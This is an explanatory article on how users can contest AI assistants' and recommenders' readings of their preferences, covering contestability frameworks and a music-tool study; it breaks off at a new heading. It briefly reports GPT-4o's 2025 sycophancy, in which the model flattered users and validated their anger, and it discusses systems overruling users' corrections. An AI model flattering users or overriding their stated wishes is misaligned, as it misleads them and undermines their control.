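# How users can contest an AI system's interpretation of their preferences

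## How AI systems read preferences, and what it means to contest a reading

AI assistants and recommender systems adapt to what each user seems to want. An assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT has to decide how long an answer should be and which facts about the user are relevant. A recommender system, the software that ranks posts on Instagram or videos on YouTube, picks what the user sees next. Because neither has direct access to the user's wishes, each interprets evidence, such as a request or a click, and acts on that reading of the user's preferences. Over time, these readings form an inferred profile, a stored set of preferences and traits that the system attributes to the user, whether or not the user ever stated them.

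Readings can be wrong, and often the evidence supports several of them about equally well. The choice between them then depends on something else, usually a default, which is the reading or setting that applies when the user has chosen nothing. Contestability is the degree to which people affected by a system can challenge what it decided or assumed and get it changed. For example, users have a good deal of contestability if they can see that an assistant has judged them impatient, object, and get longer answers from then on, but almost none if they can only notice that the answers have become thin.

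### What a system has to go on

Some evidence of a user's preferences is explicit, as when they ask for something, rate an answer, follow an account, or mention in one chat a diet that still matters two months later. Most of it is implicit, a by-product of things people do for other reasons. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a test of personalised assistants built from more than a million social media events, puts the explicit share of such signals at about 5%. Nearly 64% of the events in its sample were skips, where someone scrolled past an item. A skip may mean dislike, but the person may also have been busy or scrolling fast.

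Watching a video for longer doesn't make a user's preference any clearer. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) imagines a user who skips one video and watches another for twelve seconds, and lists six descriptions that fit. For example, the user may enjoy such videos and want more. The video may have been merely eye-catching to a user who thinks the whole genre is a waste of time, or the user may have hate-watched it. The user may also not have watched at all, because a spouse had started talking.

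Asking people what they like helps less than one might expect. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 news readers had listed with the stories they clicked. For 77% of readers, the list included the category they clicked most. But the average overlap between the listed categories and the most-clicked ones was 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The study concludes that the lists miss much of the breadth and changing circumstances of what people read, but not that the lists were false.

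Ratings and thanks need interpreting too. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied logs of real chatbot conversations and found that more than half of users' later messages in long conversations contained feedback on the previous answer. Some of the praise came from users whom the model had just helped with a request it should have refused. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals used to train GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI names the ratings as one of several likely causes, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and accepts that it is "our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

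### Ten chats and two readings

Suppose an assistant tends to write long answers, and in 8 of a user's last 10 chats the user stops reading early. One interpretation is that the user prefers short answers, in which case the assistant should write less. Another is that the user found the answer near the top and didn't need the rest, in which case the assistant should keep the answer at the top and leave the detail in place for the 2 chats in 10 when the user reads on.

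Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the amount by which the ten chats should shift the balance. Write B for "prefers brevity", F for "found the answer early" and E for the evidence:

P(B | E) / P(F | E) = [P(B) / P(F)] × [P(E | B) / P(E | F)]

The left side is the odds between the readings after the evidence, and P(B) / P(F) is the prior odds, before any evidence. The remaining factor, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence under B divided by its probability under F. If the user would stop early in any given chat with probability 0.8 under either reading, then the probability of 8 early stops in 10 chats is 45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2², about 0.30, under both B and F. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds don't change, nor would they after 80 early stops in 100 chats.

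So whoever set the prior odds has decided the matter. Given the same user and the same history, an assistant that starts at 3 to 1 in favor of brevity stays there and shortens its answers, while a competitor's assistant that starts at 1 to 3 does not. Developers seldom write these odds down, leaving them implicit in the training data, a company's instructions to its model, or cut-off values in the software.

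Jiang and colleagues publish the cut-offs their software uses to decide when a preference is lasting. The software drafts up to three candidate preferences for each event and keeps the ones that later events support. A preference with explicit support earns one point per event and counts as lasting at 20 points. One with implicit support earns half a point per event and must reach 50 points, which takes a hundred events. The researchers picked these values by seeing what worked on their data, and other values would have given the same people different profiles.

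Search engines face a real version of the example. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) defined a "good abandonment" as a search that ends without a click because the results page already met the need. For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges reviewed recordings of search sessions at Microsoft. Of 1,895 searches that ended without a click, they counted 53.2% as successes and the rest as failures. The sample deliberately overrepresented difficult sessions, so these are not the rates for search in general. Scrolling, time on the page and reworded queries help distinguish successes from failures, but a model that used them reached only 68% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

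Finer measurements of behavior have not made chatbot users' preferences much easier to predict. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked the mouse and gaze of 59 paid participants as they read chatbot answers. Some read partway and then reread what they had seen, and some barely read the answer. Software using only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a participant preferred in 55% of cases, and adding the tracking data raised this to 64%.

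In practice, the likelihood ratio is rarely exactly 1, and a developer can deliberately move it further from 1. For example, the developer could have the assistant put the answer in the last paragraph once. A user who wants brevity would probably still stop early, while a user who had been stopping at the answer would read on.

### When no amount of watching is enough

That trick works because the two readings predict different behaviour somewhere. Other pairs of readings always predict the same behaviour. For example, a user who prefers brevity and a user who wants to understand the subject thoroughly but gets impatient will both stop reading early, wherever the answer appears, but only the first would welcome shorter answers.

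*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases and lapses. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. The paper proves that any reward function fits that behaviour, given a suitable planner, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. The proof chooses a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the same behaviour whatever the person wants.

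Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out such an absurd planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and they show that absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and acts anyway. In another, the person always wants exactly what they are doing and never makes a mistake. Every explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and pursues it exactly backwards. An observer therefore needs assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them.

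Two preferences that predict the same behaviour can lead to very different outcomes once an AI acts on them. A reply to *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post on the result, gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every day. That person may want the coffee, or may wish to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. In physics, a tie of this kind would be harmless. The post describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle just as general relativity predicts, and a physicist would get the same predictions from either theory.

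The result is limited to "reasonable" programming languages, a notion that Armstrong and Mindermann can only partly define. Their further claim, that the explanation people would actually endorse is more complex than the absurd ones, is a conjecture supported by mostly qualitative arguments. They also see "no reason for despair", because modest assumptions might be enough to make inference possible again. People often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes, so they must already share such assumptions. A language model that has learned from human writing has presumably picked up many of them. *Human irrationality* (2021) notes that a more accurate model of how people err leads to better inference of what they want. For a commercial assistant, the developer still has to supply that model.

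### What a correction adds

The easiest new evidence to get is the user's own explanation. Suppose the user in the example writes, "Keep the detail, I just stop once I have what I need." A user who had been finding the answer early might write that with probability 0.2, say, and a user who prefers brevity with probability 0.01. If the odds were 3 to 1 for brevity, this one sentence changes them to 3 to 20, which a thousand chats could not do. The probability of the brevity reading falls from 75% to 13%.

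Words are behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result also covers them. The sentence changes the odds only because the calculation assumes that people mostly say what they want. Nearly everyone shares this mild assumption, but it can fail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions changes how people describe their own values.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show where the assumptions enter. They treat corrections, ratings, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off as choices from a set of options. In its simplest form their formula is:

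P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here c is what the person chose, r is a candidate for what the person wants, and r(c) measures how well the choice serves it. The sum runs over every option c′ that was open to the person. The number β measures how reliably people pick the better option. When β is zero, the system learns nothing from a correction, and when β is very high, it treats the correction as final. The developer has to assume both β and the list of options, and a wrong list can lead to misreadings. If an app has only a "shorter answers" button, a user who wants the answer first and the detail afterwards may press it because it is the closest option. The system will misread that press if it assumes the user could have asked for anything.

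A correction may apply only once or to later work too. "Too long", typed late at night, may reflect only a passing mood. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tries to tell the difference for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit software. The tool checks whether a correction should last and looks for its scope, conditions and exceptions. It does not store instructions meant for a single task, and it leaves a correction inactive if the meaning stays unclear.

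A user who complains that a response is "too long" may also be expressing a settled wish, but this is hard to tell at the time. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that judging a system by the preferences people voice during an interaction favours earlier or momentary states of mind. It proposes asking whether people still endorse how things went when they look back later, and concedes that the choice of how to elicit that judgement is value-laden.

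The hardest case is a preference about one's own preferences. Brown draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. The impatient reader may ask for short answers every day and still wish to be someone who reads the long ones. Should an assistant act on that wish? *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) contrasts a policy of "do as I say, not as I do" with one that serves people's deep preferences even where these differ from both their words and their actions. The deep-preference policy requires developers to impose norms that they did not learn from the user. It might serve the impatient reader well, but it also lets a system overrule a user's plain correction on the user's behalf, so it is important that the user can find out and object.

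### Surfacing, defaults, appeals and logs

Scholars define the scope of contestability differently. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) limit it to information that gives a person grounds to demand that a decision be revoked. On their account, the person needs only enough evidence to trigger a review, not proof of error. They also distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, which means learning what to change about oneself to get a better result next time. A user who scrolls to the bottom of every answer so that the assistant will stop trimming them is practising recourse, because the user is changing their own behaviour to make up for the system's mistake.

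Surfacing a reading means showing it to users before or after the system acts on it. A one-line explanation such as "I kept this short because you usually stop early" gives the user something to disagree with. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), people who were shown inferences from their own ChatGPT histories wanted controls ranging from blocking an inference to correcting it or restricting its use.

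An adjustable default is a starting assumption that the user can reset, such as a setting for answer length. In the terms of the example, the default is the prior the system uses when it has no information about a user, and the setting lets the user change that prior. Many people never open the settings, so an adjustable default doesn't help them.

A correction channel sends a user's objection to the system that made the reading, while an appeal channel sends it to someone else, such as an employee or a court. Users need an appeal channel when the system keeps misreading them, or when they object to the default itself, because one person's correction will not change the default for anyone else.

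An interpretation log records how the system interpreted a user's preferences, the evidence it used, and the alternatives it rejected. For example, a log could show a user that the system shortened its answers in June because they had stopped early eight times, and that it had also considered whether they stopped because they had already found the answer. Anyone reviewing an appeal has little to examine without such a log.

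### Five questions for every case

Any of these mechanisms can exist in a product and leave users about where they were. Five questions help to tell.

- Does the system show the reading? A page that lists what users said about themselves is no answer if the system acts on what it inferred.
- Is the account faithful? The reading on display should be the one that shaped the system's behaviour. It may not be, since some readings are built into the model for everybody. No individual profile would have explained why GPT-4o had started to flatter people.
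- Can the user change it? Rewriting a reading gives more control than deleting it, and far more than a button that registers displeasure.
- Does the change persist, in later sessions and in other parts of the product? Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 29 preferences that users had already voiced as corrections. With no access to the corrections, the models complied 31.6% of the time. A memory tool that retrieved past corrections raised this only to 42.5%, and explicit rules with automatic checks raised it to 70.1%.
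- How many users do it? Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 to 3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which takes a single click. A control that asks for more effort may well reach fewer, and everyone else stays with the default.

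## The Contestable AI by Design framework

Research on contestability began with automated decisions that have serious consequences, such as refusing someone a loan or a benefit. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) turned that research into a list of features designers can build and practices they can follow. It defines a contestable system as one that is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, including during its design. Most of the framework also applies to an assistant that has misinterpreted its user's preferences, although it was not written for that case.

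### Where the framework came from

The researchers searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for papers from 2016 to 2021 that mentioned AI, design, and contestability or a related word such as "dispute" or "dissent". They removed irrelevant results, including papers about contests in the sense of competitions, and kept those that described something a designer could act on. They then looked for more papers among those that the selected papers cited and those that cited them, marked the useful passages, and grouped similar ones. This gave them five features that a system can have and six practices for the people who develop and oversee it.

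Much of the idea behind the framework comes from two earlier papers. Hirsch and colleagues (2017), writing about machine learning in mental health, described contestability as humans challenging a machine's predictions. They expected models to keep making mistakes, some of them serious, and wanted the people in charge of a system to be able to step in before a prediction took effect. Marco Almada argued in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) that the means of contesting a decision should be a requirement at each stage of a system's life. This would let people object to the assumptions behind a system before it made any decisions about them.

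Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that they drew on a small set of papers, many of which proposed untested measures, and that they did not test the framework itself. Another limit they list is their assumption that a decision significantly affects someone and that a person has time to intervene. An assistant's tone matters much less than a benefit payment, so there is a limit to how much review anyone will pay for.

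### Five features, applied to blunt feedback

Suppose a novelist sends her chapters to an assistant. She once wrote "be honest" and kept sending chapters after harsh comments, so the assistant decides that she wants blunt feedback. She could just as easily want honest comments on the plot and have been putting up with the tone.

Built-in safeguards are limits that developers place on what a system can do on its own. One option is a second automated system, outside the organisation's control, that checks the first system's decisions and passes disagreements to a person. In the novelist's case, a second model could read the same chats, and the assistant would ask her about tone if the two models disagreed. A fixed rule that the assistant never adopts a harsher tone on inferred evidence alone would be simpler, and it would protect even users who never object.

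Interactive control lets someone override a decision or add context the system lacked. Alfrink and colleagues intend it mainly for "human controllers", the staff who operate a system, and only sometimes for "decision subjects", the people its decisions affect. In a benefits office, these are the caseworker and the applicant. A consumer assistant usually has no caseworker, so the novelist fills both roles. She might get a switch between "blunt" and "gentle", or a text box where she can write "blunt about the plot, gentle about the prose". The text box gives her more control because she can replace the system's interpretation with one the company hadn't thought of. Researchers have tried editable interpretations like this with musicians.

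Explanations are mainly for decision subjects, who should learn that the system has made a decision, why, and how to contest it. Alfrink and colleagues also want the system's decisions to come with a justification, which says why the decision is a good one. For example, an assistant might explain, "I'm being blunt because you asked me to be honest in March." To justify its bluntness, it would also have to say why a two-word request in March should still set its tone in August. They also suggest "sandboxing", which lets people change the inputs and see how the output changes. The novelist could remove the "be honest" message and see whether the assistant still criticizes her chapter harshly.

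Human review is for decision subjects and for third parties acting on their behalf. The reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and information beyond what the system provided, and the review should include a real exchange of arguments. *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) likewise argues that a right to contest is more than human intervention or a generic objection to the outcome. Few companies would pay an employee to discuss what kind of criticism one novelist wants. Reviewing the rule that treats "be honest" as a request for bluntness would be more affordable, since it would settle many cases at once. Alfrink and colleagues criticise existing appeal procedures for handling cases one by one, and suggest publicising appeals so that people can find others in the same position.

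Tools for scrutiny give decision subjects and outsiders information about the system as a whole, such as documentation and performance figures. The assistant's maker could publish how many users the assistant has classed as wanting blunt feedback, what evidence it used, and how many of those users later changed the setting. An outsider could then spot a bad default before any user complained.

### Six practices, from planning to monitoring

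The practices are mostly the developer's job. One of them, "agonistic" development, treats disagreement as useful and gives the people affected a continuing chance to argue with the developers. The table applies all six practices to the novelist's case.

| Practice | Stage | What it could mean for blunt feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards set in advance | Business and use-case development | Decide whether the assistant may infer tone at all, and make a way to contest it a condition of release |
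| Agonistic development | Design; procurement of training and test data | Have writers who disagree about criticism argue over what counts as a request for bluntness |
| Quality assurance during development | Building and testing | Check whether "be honest" means the same thing from different groups of users |
| Quality assurance after deployment | Deployment and monitoring | Count corrections and use them to revise the rule |
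| Risk mitigation | All stages | Teach users that the assistant infers tone from past chats |
| Third-party oversight | All stages | Give an outside auditor access to the rule and its results |

These practices can help people who never use the controls. If someone persuades the company before launch to change how its system interprets "be honest", the new default applies to every novelist who writes that instruction. However, a company can hold one consultation and ignore the results, which Alfrink and colleagues call "participation theater".

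"Contestable AI by Design" argues that people can keep disagreeing about particular decisions as long as they agree on a procedure for settling the disagreement. It does not expect developers to prevent every dispute by finding a compromise in advance.

### Narrower and more formal definitions

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, define contestability mathematically. They start with two conditions. Explanation-level contestability (XLC) requires that, for every decision, every affected person can get an explanation that they are able to turn into a challenge. System-level contestability (SLC) requires that every affected person has at least one case in which a challenge would succeed. The full measure for an AI system A is:

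Contest(A) = α · XLC + β · SLC + γ · minₛ SR(A, s)

Here SR(A, s) is the rate at which challenges by stakeholder s succeed, and the minimum is the lowest rate among stakeholders. The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. Suppose users who understand the software get the system's interpretation changed in 80% of attempts, and everyone else in 10%. The formula uses the 10%, so a system can't earn a high score by serving only its most capable users.

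The definition of success is broad, though, and includes updating the model, revising the data or triggering an audit, as well as correcting the decision. If the novelist's complaint triggers an audit, it counts as a success even if her next chapter gets the same harsh comments. Moreira and colleagues also offer a score between 0 and 1, based on a self-assessment questionnaire about eight properties such as traceability and ease of contestation. The success rate is not one of the eight, so a company could score quite well even if hardly any complaints succeed.

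Huang and Grote contrast their narrower definition with that of Alfrink and colleagues. They want to separate the question of whether anyone should use the model at all, which they call justification, from the question of whether a decision about one person should stand. The broader account combines the two. Developers have to justify the model, while the person affected has to find the error in the decision. "You've misread me" would be contestation, while "You shouldn't guess anyone's taste from two words" would be a complaint about justification.

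The distinction is useful because the two complaints require different information. But it excludes objections to a default from contestability, so the broader definition works better for interpretations of users' preferences.

Huang and Grote focus mainly on counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed an outcome, as in "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". Many can be true of the same decision, and a company can pick the ones that suit it. The assistant might tell the novelist that it would have been gentler if she had complained earlier, and not mention that it would also have been gentler if she were seventy. Huang and Grote would let people test several counterfactuals of their own, with help from a case worker. The number of queries has to be limited, because unlimited access could expose private data or let someone reconstruct the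 model.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanations reveal little about whether a decision was correct. For example, a lender might refuse an applicant, and a counterfactual explanation might show that it would have accepted someone almost identical. If the lender ought to treat the two alike, it must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be accepting the other person rather than refusing the applicant.

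The paper proves related results for two other popular methods. LIME estimates whether each factor raised or lowered the model's prediction, and Anchors looks for a set of facts that was enough to produce the decision. Even when people are right about what should matter, an explanation that conflicts with their intuitions shows only that the model goes wrong somewhere near their case.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal:

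- Incorrect data. Perhaps someone else was using the novelist's account when "be honest" was typed.
- Overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that the system never considered. The novelist might produce a letter to her editor explaining that harsh comments stop her from writing.
- Predictive multiplicity, where equally well-supported models disagree about the same person. Suppose that 70 out of 100 such models conclude that she wants bluntness and 30 conclude that she doesn't. Whichever answer is right, a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

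Predictive multiplicity resembles the problem of the user who stops reading early. Telling the novelist about the 30 dissenting models would at least show her that the assistant was too confident.

### The missing standard

The 30% figure only makes sense if there is a right answer. Freiesleben and colleagues define a correct decision partly by a fact about the person, such as whether they would repay a loan. The lender can't observe that fact in advance, but it can check whether it has followed its own rule. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her debts are too high relative to her income. Aisha can calculate the ratio herself and prove it if the bank used old figures.

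The novelist has no such calculation to do. Other people can check whether she wrote "be honest", and perhaps whether she revises more after harsh comments, but neither fact settles whether she wants harsh comments. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that even a complete record of her behaviour wouldn't settle it without further assumptions. That leaves her own word, so she both provides the evidence and judges it. If the company always takes her word, it is following an instruction rather than checking whether her preferences were interpreted correctly. If it sometimes overrules her, it needs some reason to think it knows what she wants better than she does.

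The novelist may also not know which facts about herself are relevant. Huang and Grote describe a patient with an unexplained headache whose doctor asks about recent changes in lifestyle. The patient knows the facts of their own life better than anyone, but can't tell which are relevant. In the same way, the novelist may know that she has written very little since spring without connecting this to the comments she gets. A good interviewer could help her see the connection. But even if she then writes more when the comments are gentle, she might still prefer blunt ones.

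One reply is that the novelist is contesting the assistant's authority, not its accuracy. She can refuse blunt feedback without proving that she never wanted it, just as a patient can refuse a treatment without proving the diagnosis wrong. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes legal scholars Kaminski and Urban's distinction between substantive contestation, which ties a challenge to specific grounds, and procedural contestation, which gives people a process without necessarily requiring such grounds. For her own feedback, the novelist needs only a procedure in which saying no is enough. She doesn't have to show a serious possibility of error, as Huang and Grote would require, or win an argument. But she still needs to know that the assistant has adopted an interpretation of what she wants.

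This works well when the user disagrees with the system, but it is less clear how it works when she disagrees with herself. Suppose the novelist writes in January, "Be blunt until the book is finished, even if I complain." In June, after a publisher turns her down, she writes at one in the morning, "Please just be kind."

She gave both instructions, so her authority over the assistant doesn't determine which one it should follow. If the assistant always follows the latest instruction, she can't bind herself, even after careful thought. If it follows the January instruction, it enforces her old decision against her. If it works out for itself which wish was more considered, it is interpreting her again, with more at stake than before.

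A reasonable compromise is to be kind that night and ask her a few days later whether the January instruction still holds. Even if this is the wrong choice, one gentle evening won't ruin a novel. But the compromise is also a rule about how long a wish of the moment should override a considered one. If the novelist didn't choose that rule, the developer chose it for her. The appeal to authority therefore still needs a default, though a user could at least see and change this one.

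### Can a complaints procedure leave power where it was?

A company could ask the novelist to fill in a form and then change nothing. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations publish rules and set up consultations that don't constrain them. Abiri's leading example of a private company imitating public institutions is the Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Abiri accepts that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary. But they can only legitimate how a platform uses its power over speech, not the fact that it has that power.

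There is some evidence that legal form alone can make policies seem more legitimate. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found this effect among respondents in China even without guaranteed rights or independent courts, and even for censorship of online speech.

A complaints procedure also leaves the work to the person complaining. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey by Myers West in which 245 users chose not to appeal, some because they didn't know how and others because they expected no response. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* found that contesting a public service's decision was burdensome and that applicants might not succeed without support. It also describes a case in which administrators had to ask about an applicant's circumstances before refusing them. An assistant could similarly ask before it turns blunt, so the novelist might never need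 to complain.

For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and asked them to consider a French system that predicts welfare fraud among 13 million households. The experts stressed that explanations and contestation are ineffective if the policy behind a system is flawed.

Defenders of complaints procedures can cite research on procedural justice, which studies how the fairness of a process affects people's willingness to accept the result. Abiri draws on Tom Tyler's finding that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they have had a say and the authority has treated them neutrally, respectfully and with a clear explanation. Schmude and colleagues cite a study in which participants saw a procedure as fairer when it included ways to contest the decision. But these findings concern how fair a procedure feels,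 so they don't remove the worry that an empty procedure can feel fair too.

It would be better to make the appeals procedure harder to ignore. Abiri would not let the company choose which cases the reviewer may hear, and would guarantee the reviewer access to the records. Appeals should lead to visible remedies and policy changes, with the outcomes listed in a public register. Alfrink and colleagues want developers to account for the decisions that led to a dispute, because developers could otherwise use the procedure to cover for negligence.

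People affected by such systems ask for similar things. Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 citizens who had rented out their homes, and found that they wanted help making sense of decisions, support in contesting them, and a clear account of who was responsible. If a thousand novelists complain and each gets a gentler tone, they all benefit, but the company gives up some power only if their complaints can also force it to reconsider why "be honest" makes its assistant harsh.

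## An experiment in which musicians could edit the AI's interpretation

The novelist with the blunt assistant might want to rewrite its interpretation of "be honest" herself. *Who Decides How Knowing Becomes Doing?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that gave musicians this kind of control. The 180 participants described a piece of music in words, and a tool running on OpenAI's GPT-4o composed it. A request for "flowing melancholy" doesn't specify the key, rhythm or instruments, and Hu and colleagues argue that models fill such gaps with whatever is most common in their training data. The experiment tested whether musicians gain control over these choices when they can see them, and whether they gain more when they can also change them.

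### Three versions of one tool

The versions differed in what users could do with the steps between the request and the music.

- The baseline hid the steps. Users who disliked the result could only reword the request.
- The transparency-only version listed the steps, such as a decision to make an irregular rhythm regular. Users could read the list but not change it.
- Mutelier, short for "Music Atelier", let users delete steps, add new ones and attach notes, and then composed again from the edited list. It also warned them when the music was drifting back to common patterns, and offered alternative branches that kept the unusual ideas.

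Hu and colleagues recruited 60 beginners with at most a year of composing experience, 60 intermediates with one to ten years, and 60 advanced musicians with more than ten. Everyone used all three versions for two weeks each, with a week off in between, and the order varied from person to person. With each version, they completed three set tasks, such as writing an accompaniment to a melody, and worked on a project of their own. They then rated 15 statements about that version on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers also logged what participants did and interviewed six of them, two from each group.

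### "Gentle but slightly unstable"

One of the beginners, a first-year conservatory student, asked for a piano phrase that was "gentle but slightly unstable". The baseline produced slow broken chords in C major. She tried "fragile" and then "wavering", and got the same safe chords. She felt the system was deciding for her what "gentle" meant.

In Mutelier, the student could see how the tool had interpreted her request. It had translated "gentle" as a slow tempo and "unstable" as a suspension, which is a note held over from one chord into the next, where it clashes. But the plan also resolved the suspension by moving the clashing note to one that fits. The student objected to this, so she deleted that step and added the comment "leave second unresolved" (a second is the interval between two neighbouring notes). The next version left the clashes unresolved, and she said it was closer to what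 she had imagined.

So she had been blaming the wrong word. Her edit did not change how the tool interpreted "gentle". The tool had chosen a clash for "unstable", but another step cancelled it. She could hardly have discovered this by trying synonyms.

Seeing the steps seems to help other people find the problem too. In *Decomposing the Associative Chain*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) played eight AI-generated pieces to 60 people and showed half of them how the features of each piece related to its theme. When the researchers asked for improvements, these listeners suggested changing a particular feature to bring out a particular quality more often than the others did, and less often said only that something didn't fit. Nobody acted on the suggestions, so it is unclear whether they would have improved the music.

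The student also had to know what a suspension is. Someone without musical training could have read the same step without realizing it was the one to delete.

### Seeing a mistake and being unable to stop it

The ratings were lowest for the baseline, higher for the transparency-only version and highest for Mutelier. The order was the same for all three groups of statements, which covered whether users could dispute the tool's interpretation and steer the process, and whether their unusual ideas survived. Hu and colleagues give the averages only in a chart, without exact scores or significance tests, so it is hard to say how large or reliable the differences are.

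The interviews help explain why seeing the AI's interpretation wasn't enough without being able to edit it. A songwriter wanted an uneven rhythm with seven beats to the bar (7/8), but the baseline kept changing it to the four beats of most pop music. In the transparency-only version, he could see the step that did this, along with other steps he didn't want, but he didn't know where to begin and couldn't stop it. In Mutelier, he replaced the step with "keep 7/8 pulse", and the next version of the music stayed in 7/8.

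A professional musician who works with Cantonese opera had a similar problem with open fifths, which are bare two-note chords. The tool kept adding a third note. In the transparency-only version, he saw this step and typed an explicit instruction not to add the note, but the tool still added it. This suggests that better wording would not always have been enough.

The ranking is weaker evidence than these cases. Several of the statements describe features that only some versions had. One is about being able to challenge specific steps of the system's reasoning, but the baseline showed no steps, so it was bound to score badly. None of the statements is about the quality of the music, and the study reports no comparison by listeners who didn't know which version had produced a piece. The researchers had also built Mutelier themselves, and participants could probably guess which version they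 were supposed to prefer.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of editing, because Mutelier added warnings and branches too. Either could have raised its ratings, especially on whether unusual ideas survived, since the branches are meant to preserve them. A fourth version with only editing would have separated the effects. But the student and the songwriter got what they wanted after editing a step, so editing probably accounts for at least some of the benefit.

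### When the edit doesn't work

The Cantonese opera musician was eventually able to delete the step he objected to in Mutelier, and he added an instruction to keep the open fifths and the sliding ornaments. The next version only partly reflected these changes. He still valued being able to change the reasoning, because he wanted the AI to stop redefining what counts as legitimate in his tradition. But a user who cares mainly about the music would be less satisfied, and Hu and colleagues don't report how often edits failed in this way.

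*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) points to one possible cause. Researchers edited the written reasoning of two small open models that had to work out which files they were allowed to move. After a model finished its plan, they reversed the statement in its reasoning about whether a file was locked. This changed whether the model moved the file in only one pair of test cases. In one example, the edited text listed a file as unlocked, but a later line still said not to touch it, and the model left it alone. An editing tool may therefore need to make the model redo everything that depends on the edited step. GPT-4o may have behaved differently when writing music, but this result is a reason to check that an editable interpretation reflects what the model acts on.

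Editing also took effort, and the kind of effort depended on experience. Beginners were often unsure when to intervene and what to change. Intermediate musicians had to keep checking whether the tool had smoothed out their ideas. One of them, a music teacher, wanted to keep a harsh chord and, while disputing the tool's interpretation, realised that the original request had been vague. This was useful to learn, but it took work that the baseline did not require.

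Hu and colleagues warn that editing could reinforce the divide between experts and novices, though they also say that beginners benefited most and that advanced users gave lower ratings. Both can be true, because a beginner can feel much more in control than before and still edit far less effectively than a professional. Comparing the groups' edits would have helped to show whether editing reinforces the divide.

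Some beginners may not notice there is anything to edit. One hobbyist asked the baseline for something "bright" with unusual colours and kept getting a piano in C major. After a few tries he decided this might be what "bright" means and stopped asking for other instruments.

### Does editing give people more control?

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, but *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a close equivalent with robots. Its 35 participants told a pair of robot arms to do kitchen tasks such as setting a table. One version of the software hid the robot's plan, one showed its main steps, and one let people inspect and edit it in detail. Average ratings of how much control people felt they had were 3.15 with the plan hidden and 3.50 with it editable, a statistically significant difference. The version that only showed the main steps did not differ significantly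 from either.

This supports part of what Hu and colleagues found. Showing people the plan did not give them a detectable sense of control, but the study couldn't establish that letting them edit it was better. Editing made the work more demanding, with a standard workload score of 37.9 for the editable plan and 29.9 for the one they could only view. That difference was significant only for the easiest task, clearing a table, where one participant found the extra controls unnecessary. The robots did not complete significantly more of their tasks when people could edit the plan.

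How people respond to an editable interpretation also depends on what they would otherwise be doing. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) tested a photo editor that turns a request such as "make the leaves pop" into a set of adjustable sliders. Of 12 experienced users, 11 preferred it to choosing the controls themselves, but on average they felt less in control. They could change the AI's proposals but didn't always understand why it had made them. One user also found that a slider at its maximum still didn't go far enough, so the system's interpretation limited how much that user could correct.

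*DimSteer* (2026) gave 16 people sliders for adjusting the style of AI-written text. Fourteen said the sliders took less effort than the alternative interface, but only nine felt more in control with them.

### Would ordinary users edit anything?

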